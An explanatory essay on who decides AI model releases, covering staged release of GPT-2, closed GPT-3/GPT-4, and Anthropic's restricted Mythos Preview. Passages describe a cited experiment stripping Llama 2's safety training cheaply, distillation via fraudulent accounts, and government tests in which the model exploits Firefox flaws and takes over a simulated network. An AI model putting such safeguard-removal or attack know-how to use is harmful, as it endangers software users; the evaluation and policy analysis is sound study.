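# Who decides when an AI model is safe to release: restriction for safety and restriction for profit

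## How AI models are released, and the two reasons to restrict them

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by a long and expensive training process. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Releasing a model means letting people outside the developer use it. Developers can do this in many ways, from keeping the file on their own machines and selling the model's answers to publishing the file for anyone to copy.

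Developers have mostly decided for themselves how to release their models. Irene Solaiman noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that no standards body existed to define a responsible release. The choice matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some developers have withheld such models from the public, citing danger. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019, the first well-known case. The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected companies in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Such a restriction may protect the public, but it may also make money, and outsiders have trouble telling which the developer had in mind.

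### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman looked at generative AI systems that developers made known between 2018 and 2022 and ordered them along a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still control or take back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | Nothing, or an announcement with hand-picked samples | Everything, including whether the public knows that the model exists |
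| Chosen partners | Use of the model by organisations that the developer has vetted | Who gets in, for what purpose and for how long |
| Hosted service | A website or app for sending requests and reading answers | Price, filters, records of use, bans, and the model itself, which the developer can change or switch off |
| Programming interface (API) | A connection through which other companies build the model into their own software | The same, plus quotas and rules for each application |
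| Downloadable weights | A copy to run, alter and pass on | Licence terms, and any training data or code that the developer holds back |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Practically nothing |

Solaiman also counts staged release as a level, though it is really a schedule. The developer moves down the table in steps, or releases larger and larger versions, and uses the time between steps to watch for abuse and study possible harms. She found no standard length for these pauses and thought that substantial research takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can cut the schedule short. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

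Chosen partners can leak access on a smaller scale. They can share passwords or screens, and a partner who holds the weights can send them to others. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, but not a reliable one once people can download the model.

The main dividing line in the table is between API access and downloads. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards (the filters and other measures that block dangerous uses) or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. Hosted access, by contrast, can be withdrawn quickly. In a notice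 reprinted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Anthropic told customers in June 2026 that it had to disable two new models for all of them, on the same day that a US government directive arrived.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond Release* that people can't always use what a developer makes available. Llama 3.1 405B is free to download, but they calculate that running it takes at least eight high-end chips, or about $200,000 up front before the cost of servers. So open weights may reach fewer people than a closed model with a cheap subscription. A developer can also restrict access by setting a high price, without having to mention safety.

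### Structured access

Most of the disputed restrictions keep the model on the developer's machines and let selected people use it remotely. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and gave its main defence. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. For example, OpenAI, which offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020, treated keyword extraction as generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round those rules by retraining the model or building their own version.

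The argument depends on a model being both information and a tool. Shevlane thinks that withholding part of the information is a poor way to prevent misuse, because no partial release gives recipients enough to do good but too little to do harm. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A developer can instead let people use the model without giving them a copy, which allows it to permit some uses and block others. It can also change those permissions later, whereas it cannot take back information it has released.

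Under structured access, the developer controls who can use the model. Shevlane says an obvious criticism is that this centralises power in companies with a commercial interest in selling AI services. He describes the arrangement for GPT-3, his leading example, as partly commercial and partly a response to the fear that an openly published model would be used to mass-produce disinformation.

### Precautionary and commercial restriction

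A restriction on access to an AI model can be precautionary, commercial or both. A precautionary restriction limits access because the model or its users might cause harm, before anyone has proved that they would. A commercial one is meant to earn more money, protect a lead over competitors or save computing power.

The most obvious commercial reason to restrict a model is to charge more for it. A company that sells to only a few customers can choose the ones who will pay the most and negotiate with each separately.

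Another reason to restrict a model is to prevent copying. Rivals can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this to its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A model is harder to copy when fewer people can query it. Anthropic also uses the same mechanism to protect both the public and its product. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic sold to the public, hands attempts at distillation and certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

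A company that is short of computing power also has to ration access to its models. Serving one more customer used to cost an internet company almost nothing, but AI models need expensive chips for every answer. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes the analyst Doug O'Laughlin as saying that "marginal costs now exist again." Anthropic was open about rationing Fable 5. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that subscribers would lose the model from their plans after an introductory period and get it back when "sufficient capacity allows".

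The benefit from publicity is harder to identify. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that it is powerful, and Stratechery expresses some sympathy for cynics who see such warnings as marketing. The benefit from favour with regulators is even harder to identify, since it may take years to appear. A developer that has voluntarily held back a model can cite that decision when legislators ask whether the industry needs rules, or it can push for rules that it already meets and its rivals don't.

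From outside, a restriction with any of these motives can look like a precaution. At its launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden limit that made it less useful to anyone building a competing frontier model. Anthropic soon gave up the secrecy and said it would tell users when a weaker model took over requests for such work. It said the limit was for safety, because it did not want to speed up developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, but the limit also hampers competitors. Outsiders can't tell from the limit which reason carried more weight, and the company's staff may not have separated the two either.

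Releasing a model openly does not prove that a company is acting in the public interest, because openness can also serve its commercial interests. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, uses the term "strategic market openness" for leading AI firms' reasons for giving models away while competing for technological leadership. A company that publishes its weights and condemns a rival's secrecy may have as much money at stake as the rival.

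### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a firm would earn 10 from releasing its new model broadly and 12 from selling it to a few chosen customers. The managers would restrict the model even if they saw no danger in it, because restriction earns more, and they would also restrict it if they were badly worried. Someone who sees only the restriction therefore can't tell what motivated it.

Now suppose that restricted sale would earn 4. Restriction costs the firm 6, and managers who cared only about income would release the model to everyone. If they restrict anyway, they must put a value of more than 6 on something else, and harm avoided is the obvious candidate. Write *B* for the income from broad release, *R* for the income from restricted sale and *H* for the value that the managers put on avoiding harm. They restrict when

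*R* + *H* > *B*.

With *R* at 12 this holds even if *H* is zero. With *R* at 4 it holds only if *H* is greater than 6.

Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, argues that the company behind Mythos must have a good reason for leaving "a ton of money on the table". That inference is fair if a firm gives up 6 but has no value if it gains 2, and outsiders rarely have the figures to tell which is true. Nobody observes the income from a release that didn't happen. A chip shortage also changes the figures, because a firm that cannot serve the public cannot earn 10 from it. *R* must also include later income. If a reputation for restraint brings in another 7 the following year, the firm that seemed to give up 6 has come out 1 ahead.

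Even a real sacrifice shows only what the managers believe, because *H* is their own estimate of the danger and can be wrong. OpenAI may have been sincere but mistaken about GPT-2, for example. Romero leans towards thinking that the company was genuinely worried, and Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* says the worry turned out to be overblown.

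### Motive, correctness and legitimacy

Arguments about withheld models tend to mix up three separate questions: whether the developer is sincere, whether it has judged the danger correctly, and whether it has any right to make the decision. A company might restrict a model purely for profit and, by luck, withhold one that really is dangerous. Another might be sincere and correct about the danger but still have no right to decide for everyone.

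Stratechery comes close to this last position. It grants that Anthropic believes its own safety arguments, but calls their fit with Anthropic's business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". It describes that sincerity as part of the concern, since people convinced of their good intentions can justify a great deal.

Legitimacy here means the right to decide for others. Developers' power and skill do not give them that right. They have the power to decide, at least until a government steps in, but only some of the skill. Solaiman accepts that developers probably understand their own systems best, but says that one organisation rarely has the range of expertise needed to understand the effects on society.

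Shevlane makes a good case that publishing the weights would not solve the problem, even though it would leave nobody in charge. Borrowing a distinction from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, he says that open release gives each user the freedom to use the technology but no power over how others use it. People who could be harmed by misuse get no more say than they had before. If democracy means that those affected can influence how a technology is built and used, open release may even make it harder, because there is no longer anyone whose decisions a community could govern. Shevlane would rather keep access structured and have governments or independent civil society bodies set the rules.

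### Differential access

Some AI abilities, such as finding flaws in software, help both attackers and defenders. Differential access, an approach to AI in cybersecurity set out in detail in 2025, aims to give defenders a head start. The developer promotes wide use of low-risk abilities, manages access to riskier ones in tiers, and denies access to the most dangerous ones by default. It makes exceptions only for a few defenders, chosen by how securely they can handle the model and how much the rest of society depends on them. Developers usually put this approach into practice through a trusted access programme, which gives vetted organisations abilities withheld from the public.

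The approach has drawbacks, which its proponents acknowledge. If attackers steal an equivalent model or find one with open weights, every defender left off the list is worse off than before. Schools, water utilities and health services are attractive targets with little money for security, and strict vetting is likely to exclude them.

Differential access also makes a developer's motives harder to judge. Operating system makers and large security vendors should be the first defenders to get access, because their fixes protect everyone else, but they are also among the richest potential customers. Giving early access to large technology companies is therefore equally consistent with a precaution and a sales strategy. Free access for the volunteers who maintain widely used software would be stronger evidence of a safety motive, as would a stated point at which the head start ends.

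### Questions to ask of a restriction

Since the act of restricting reveals so little, the surrounding facts have to do most of the work. Five questions bring them out.

- **What harm did the developer name, and who checked it?** A specific claim, such as an ability to break into a particular kind of software, is one that outsiders can test. A general warning is not.
- **What did the restriction cost or earn?** The answer should count later income, and should allow for customers whom the developer had no capacity to serve.
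- **How did the developer choose the recipients?** Published criteria make it possible to compare the people admitted with the people who most needed the model.
- **What would end the restriction?** A precaution should lapse when defenders have made their repairs or safeguards have passed their tests. If no such condition exists, it can last for as long as it pays.
- **Who could contest it?** Rejected applicants, competitors and members of the public who bear the risk may have nobody to appeal to except the company that made the decision.

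## GPT-2 to GPT-4: from staged release to closed models

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with nothing to sell, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage a user typed in by repeatedly predicting the next word. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described samples that stayed coherent for a page or more, though getting a good one usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model also made errors, sometimes writing about fires burning under water.

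OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and a paper on the method, but kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It gave no measurement of how much GPT-2 would help with any of this.

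OpenAI also did not claim that it could stop the technology from spreading. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later co-founded Anthropic, which withheld Mythos seven years after that announcement.

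### Four sizes in nine months

The February announcement contained no schedule for releasing the rest. MIT Technology Review pointed out that OpenAI began using the term "staged release" only in May, when it published the next version. The larger versions had more parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, and produced more coherent text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Work before the next step |
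| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | 8% | Talks with other laboratories and with the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies and civil society groups |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Outside partners study the two larger versions; OpenAI publishes samples of the model's output for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Partners continue their studies; OpenAI watches how people use the new version |
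| November | 1,558 million | 100% | None: this was the last step |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected the count.

In May OpenAI said it had considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand existed for good uses. It believed that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding that version would have done little to protect the public.

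Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Cornell tested whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect text from versions retrained on a specialised subject.

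### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people to judge whether news articles were credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked which of GPT-2's samples to show readers, because a real disinformation team would probably do the same, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

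OpenAI reported in November that readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 at 6.07 on a ten-point scale, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. The first rough doubling in size raised the score by 0.65, and the second raised it by only 0.19. OpenAI said this small second increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

The scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Cornell recruited paid participants online. In one experiment, about 125 people read each version of a story on North Korea, and the researchers tested the three model sizes on different dates, so a gap of 0.19 may partly reflect who took part. A propagandist would also want to change people's views, not just be believed, and the Cornell researchers found that reading the machine's articles did little to change views on policy.

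Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that they wanted to or that the results would serve them better than the propaganda they already wrote.

OpenAI's own search for misuse found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company concluded that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Until November OpenAI had released only the smaller versions, so the search could reveal little about how people would use the largest. Anyone using GPT-2 competently for spam would also have been hard to notice, because nobody could reliably recognise its text.

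OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Most writing online was human, so even at that rate most of the detector's flags could be false. If 100 posts in 10,000 come from the model, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it flags 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about five flags in six are false. At 99.9% accuracy it would flag about 100 machine posts and 10 human ones. In August OpenAI had said that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

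In November OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model anyway, together with the detector, and conceded that the detector would also help people evade detection. It had never made good detection a condition of release, and it had set no threshold that any of the studies had to meet. Its partners supplied information between release stages, and OpenAI then decided as it thought best.

### Two graduates copy the model

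In August 2019, two days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen put a copy of the full-size model online. They had just finished master's degrees at Brown University and had no earlier experience with language models. WIRED reported that they used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained why they released their replica. OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to reproduce, and they had shown that it wasn't. Since many others could do the same, they thought it better for researchers to have a large model to study, particularly as such models were then the best tools for recognising machine-written text. They also told WIRED that, by OpenAI's own figures, the full model would be little more dangerous than the one OpenAI had released that Tuesday.

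Gokaslan and Cohen's model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that the model looked slightly weaker from the published figures and that nobody had had time to test it properly. He acknowledged that more and more people could do such work, but wanted them to talk to OpenAI before releasing anything. Gokaslan and Cohen had tried to, but the lead author of the GPT-2 paper did not reply to their email because, an OpenAI spokesperson said, he "gets a lot of email".

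Copying GPT-2 was easier in August than in February, partly because other people had published their work in between. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that appeared in May, and kept most of its settings. They also used a component that OpenAI had published with its small models. OpenAI had said it was buying time, and it got about six months, so treating the copy as proof that the withholding was futile from the start, as people often do, goes too far.

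The episode exposed a weakness in any voluntary restriction of this kind, because the restraint of everyone else had little effect once two people disagreed. OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, none of which had released it. Connor Leahy, who described his own copy in *Addendum*, had invited readers to argue him out of his position and eventually held the model back.

Withholding also had a lasting effect on research. OpenAI never published GPT-2's training data, even after releasing the full model, so Gokaslan and Cohen built a substitute called OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), it became the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February. The university lists Facebook's RoBERTa among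 the systems that OpenWebText helped to develop. OpenAI had built its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa, so the detector depended indirectly on a substitute for the data OpenAI had withheld.

### The argument over the decision

Critics began objecting within a day of the announcement. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release, arguing that it had received too little serious attention, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI had decided wrongly. The digital rights group EFF also left that question open, but complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. This objection holds even if the model was dangerous, because outsiders without the model or the evidence can only take the developer's word.

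Other researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. WIRED reported that some derided the idea because GPT-2 wandered into nonsense, could not stick to particular facts, and wrote less effective falsehoods than people do.

Press coverage strengthened the suspicion that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of articles about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI had also let WIRED's journalists try the model while keeping it from most researchers. Withholding the model did bring OpenAI general news coverage, which a laboratory seldom gets when it publishes everything on the first day, but none of this shows that OpenAI withheld it to get attention.

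Outside researchers could read about GPT-2's results, but they could not examine the full model for bias or look for ways to detect its text unless OpenAI had chosen them as partners. Gokaslan and Cohen had to guess at the details of how OpenAI had evaluated the model.

OpenAI's answer was mainly about the models that would follow GPT-2. It expected safety concerns to grow and wanted the field to work out how to handle a dangerous model before one existed. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on similar grounds, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people would misuse their releases.

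Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI wrote in November that it had kept to its plan to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. By then this was the main reason for the schedule. It was a respectable reason for delay, but it no longer had much to do with protecting the public from GPT-2.

### Whether the caution was a mistake

No wave of machine-written propaganda followed the November release, and many people concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The lack of known misuse is evidence against the danger, but how strong it is depends on how likely anyone was to notice misuse. If someone in February had put the chance of serious misuse at 10%, and a search like OpenAI's would uncover it half the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 5%. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy adds a little more evidence, since strangers could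 download something close to the full model for more than two months before OpenAI released its own, and OpenAI still found no misuse.

Even if the danger turned out to be low, that would not make the decision to delay release unreasonable at the time. A short delay can be justified as a precaution against a harm that probably won't happen, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns. The delay may also have reduced the harm by giving people time to prepare, although nobody has shown that it did.

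The decision looks weaker when judged by what OpenAI knew then. In February it listed specific harms but had tested none of them. The studies that might have justified the restriction came later, and they mostly supported release. The last step is the hardest to defend as a precaution, because from August the public had both a version whose output readers found almost as credible as the full model's and a close copy of the full model. Withholding GPT-2 for a few months to study it was sensible, but by the autumn the restriction protected very little.

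Jack Clark has since become warier of this kind of reasoning. In remarks quoted by Willison (2024), he says that using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy is a big problem when their severity is so hard to predict. He also warns that governments rarely give back powers. But he stands by a less noticed recommendation in the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Such monitoring would have given OpenAI some of the evidence it lacked.

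### GPT-3 becomes a product

GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI never published the weights for any size of the model. In June 2020 it began to offer GPT-3 through an API, which it called its first commercial product, and by September it had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020). The API gave OpenAI the control over users that Shevlane describes and also let it charge them.

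In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services. The two companies had announced a multiyear partnership the year before. Each emphasized the part of the deal that suited its audience. OpenAI stressed that its other customers would notice no change, while Microsoft (2020) said it would "exclusively license" the model. The two descriptions are compatible if other customers could send requests to GPT-3 but only Microsoft had wider rights to it.

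OpenAI's incentives changed once it had a product to sell. It gave up little income by holding back GPT-2, because it was not selling anything, and it could end the restriction by publishing a file. Publishing GPT-3 would have allowed anyone with enough chips to compete with OpenAI's only product, and would have made Microsoft's licence nearly worthless. The fear of mass-produced disinformation may have been just as sincere in 2020, but it was no longer the only reason for the restriction, and the revenue gave OpenAI a reason to keep the model closed even if that fear faded.

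### GPT-4 and the joint reason

In 2019, OpenAI described how GPT-2 worked but kept the model from the public. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did the reverse, selling access to the model without explaining how it worked. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It gives no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, data or training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

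The secrecy limited what outsiders could verify. OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public benchmark, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. It also checked for overlap between the training data and the exams and other tests, but outsiders could not repeat those checks without knowing what was in the data. The Verge quoted Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI, who said the "open" in OpenAI's name no longer applied. Other critics told The Verge that the secrecy made it harder to develop safeguards against threats GPT-4 might pose.

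OpenAI deserves some credit for mentioning competition, since it could have cited safety alone. But a joint reason is almost impossible to check. Outsiders test a stated reason by looking for a situation where it and the rival explanation would lead to different decisions. Here, a company worried only about competitors would hide its training method, and so would a company worried only that reckless developers might copy it. Either worry would be enough to keep the details secret, so outsiders couldn't tell if the other disappeared.

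OpenAI could have separated its two reasons, competition and safety, more clearly by saying which applied to each withheld detail. A training method might plausibly help a careless rival build a dangerous model, but the type of hardware seems much less likely to, so a claim of danger there would have invited questions. OpenAI could also have set an expiry date for the secrecy. Commercial secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, so anything withheld after that date would have needed a safety reason. Instead, OpenAI gave both reasons for all the details in one sentence. It planned to show further details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against openness, but the report did not name them or promise to publish their advice.

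Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, was more forthcoming in an interview at Stanford, transcribed by STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship programme. Asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed money, he replied that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the main reason. He said OpenAI was still "in the competitive phase", but he expected safety to become the main reason as the models improved. This insider account is about the best evidence available on how OpenAI weighed the two reasons.

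Sutskever went further in the interview with The Verge, saying of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that publishing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful. Boucher, in *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI*, replied that Sutskever had inadvertently made a strong case against leaving such a technology to a profit-making company. Boucher has a point, because showing that a technology is too dangerous for everyone to have doesn't settle who should have it. Sutskever's argument supports putting a public body in charge at least as well as it supports OpenAI.

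Even the commercial benefit of OpenAI's move away from openness is uncertain. In 2025, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* raised the question of whether the move was unnecessary and perhaps bad for the company's business. If so, OpenAI may have kept its secrets for competitive reasons and gained nothing, which makes it even harder to infer a motive from the results.

### Staged release as a voluntary norm

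In 2019 the norm OpenAI hoped for began to form. Hugging Face built a chatbot on GPT-2 and chose not to release the large version. Grover's developers held back their larger models while they studied detection, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched what others had made public. OpenAI drafted a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models with researchers. It also worked with the Partnership on AI on questions for scientists to ask before they publish.

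The Partnership issued its recommendations for researchers, research managers, conferences and journals in 2021, but it could not enforce them. They also suited the laboratories of 2019, which published papers and files, better than companies selling access to a service. A conference can ask the writer of a paper to discuss possible misuse, but it has no influence over a company that submits no paper.

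Coordination had been awkward even among organisations that wanted it. In August 2019, OpenAI said that it was hard to know whom to approach at other organisations about unreleased research, and that these talks meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems. Those difficulties grew once the systems were worth a lot of money.

After GPT-2, developers continued to give selected outsiders early access to their models and to widen access gradually. They largely dropped the final stage, in which everyone gets the weights, and they still chose the testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, warned that testers may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that critical testers would not depend on the developer's goodwill. Solaiman,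 who had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, wrote in 2023 that the staged release had sparked debate, but that some experts still recommended the tactic.

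## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer chooses who gets access

Anthropic had many relevant measurements when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 after listing the harms it feared but measuring none of them. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker could use) and turning them into exploits (working attacks). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

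Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It expected others to build models with the same skills soon, and it wanted the makers of important software to fix their products first, so it started Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive work.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company never trained the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so the restriction also kept the public from using it for other tasks. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that it trusted to block only the dangerous uses.

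### Members, credits and price

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

Published partner totals vary. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts twelve major technology partners, apparently because Anthropic listed itself among them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* refers to more than 40 of the world's biggest tech companies, but 40 was the number of additional members, and one participant, the Linux Foundation, is a nonprofit. Anthropic later put the number of initial partners at roughly 50. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced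 about 150 more in over 15 countries, for a total of about 200. The new partners had to meet security requirements before they could start, so fewer than 200 may have been using the model at that point.

Anthropic did not explain in its April announcement how it had chosen among the many organisations that maintain critical software. In June it gave more detail, saying that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic and estimating that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few members in the first group.

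Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. This was about five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. The company also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they could apply for access to the model through a separate Anthropic scheme.

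The credits would come to about $2 million per member if shared equally among the first 50. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. Plenty of medium-sized companies could afford that but went without the model, mainly because Anthropic had not selected them.

### What Anthropic could prove

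In April, Anthropic could describe only a few of the flaws that Mythos had found, because over 99% were still unrepaired and publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. For some of the others, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, and any change to the document would give a different hash. Once Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can therefore check that it already had the finding on the date it claimed, but they can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

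The claim of "thousands" was an extrapolation. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported on a larger sample of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical and that people, mostly at outside security firms, had since checked. Of these, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62%, deserved the high or critical rating. If the same proportion held for all 6,202 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, nearly 3,900 would deserve the rating, which still supports the claim of thousands.

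The best independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

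The second was a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

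With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The exercise was also easier than a real attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked many of the usual security tools, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos also failed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which was built around industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the office part of the network rather than on the equipment.

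A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute as saying that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much of the improvement was luck, but a restriction based on the April results would have relied on an underestimate of what the model could do by May.

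### Two sets of numbers about Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the web browser Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough, since the code and probably the effort differed. Davi Ottenheimer, a persistent critic of Anthropic who writes on the site flyingpenguin, disputes the 271 figure. But Mozilla had to fix these flaws itself, so it had little reason to exaggerate the count. The number is good evidence that the model helps defenders. It is weaker evidence that the model helps attackers, who have to turn a flaw into an exploit before they can use it.

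Anthropic also tested how well the models could write exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Ottenheimer examined the details of the test in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed them. Anthropic ran the test on one component of the browser, without the protective layers that surround it on a real computer. Mythos had five tries at each of 50 groups of crashes, so it succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%. Almost all of those successes relied on the same two flaws, and when Anthropic removed them, the rate fell to 4.4%.

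The 181 exploits were not 181 different ways into Firefox, and Ottenheimer is right that many readers will have taken them that way. But he goes too far when he calls the model's advance little more than a rounding error. Opus 4.6 had access to the same two flaws and almost never managed to exploit them. By Ottenheimer's own account, another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, identified the same two as promising but couldn't turn them into working exploits. The ability to do so matters most, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works.

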